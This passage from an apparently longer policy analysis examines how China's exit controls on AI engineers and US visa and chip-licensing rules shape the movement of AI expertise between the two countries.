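China's new exit rules are a separate measure, though news reports often discuss them together.

| Measure | Date | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for foreign travel by some AI staff at private firms | Reported in May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
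| Approval for travel by some of their families | Reported in September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans in cases that include threats to industrial and technological security | In force since 15 September 2026 | Government rules |

Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that China's exit controls specifically target people who work in AI, batteries and rare earths. The Business Times describes the rules more broadly, as covering cases from criminal investigations to possible breaches of technological security. Prior also cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek had asked some staff to hand over their passports.

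China has reportedly used exit bans in at least one AI case. Manus, a Beijing start-up, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

A travel ban can stop an engineer from taking a job in California, so it should work best at keeping the judgement she has gained through experience from leaving with her. It does much less to protect an idea that she could send in an encrypted message, and nothing to protect methods that her employer has published. Few experienced staff seem to have left Chinese labs for American frontier labs even before the travel restrictions, so China may be giving up a good deal to prevent a small loss.

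Travel restrictions most obviously harm the engineers and their families. Employers also lose what their staff would have learned at conferences abroad, which is a particular problem for a company still catching up. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," the economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero told the German broadcaster DW.

Bloomberg also suggested that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. An engineer thinking of returning to China from Google would have to consider that she might not be able to leave again. Discouraging such returns could hurt Chinese labs more than the occasional departure does, because returnees bring frontier experience.

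No one has measured this effect well yet. The recruiters' count of returnees stops in April 2026, just before the first report of the curbs, and the Carnegie Endowment's latest data come from papers at a 2025 conference. If fewer people return from now on, the curbs might be one reason, but changes in American pay or immigration policy could also cause the drop.

### Who gets into the United States?

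American visa rules mostly control who may enter the country and work there, so they affect the flow of know-how less directly. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for 12 months, on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The government later said the payment generally didn't apply to people already in the country who were changing to H-1B status, such as students finishing a doctorate. The payment is small compared with a senior researcher's pay at a frontier lab, but it would be a much larger burden for a start-up or a university.

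In February 2026 the government also began to favour higher-paid applicants when it had more H-1B requests than places. That should help frontier labs, which pay well, and hurt employers that hire junior researchers.

The visa limits on Chinese researchers with military ties may keep some know-how from reaching China, but only by stopping people who haven't yet learned anything in the United States. If a Chinese engineer can't renew her visa after three years at an American lab, the government has sent her experience abroad without even the delay that garden leave would impose.

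Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. The rule can stop an engineer from passing on what she has learned from experience, even if she takes no files, but she may have to give up her job to comply. It generally does not cover an American who joins a Chinese company to train ordinary language models. Extending it to that work would be difficult because officials would have to separate the methods worth controlling from the large amount of AI knowledge that is already public.
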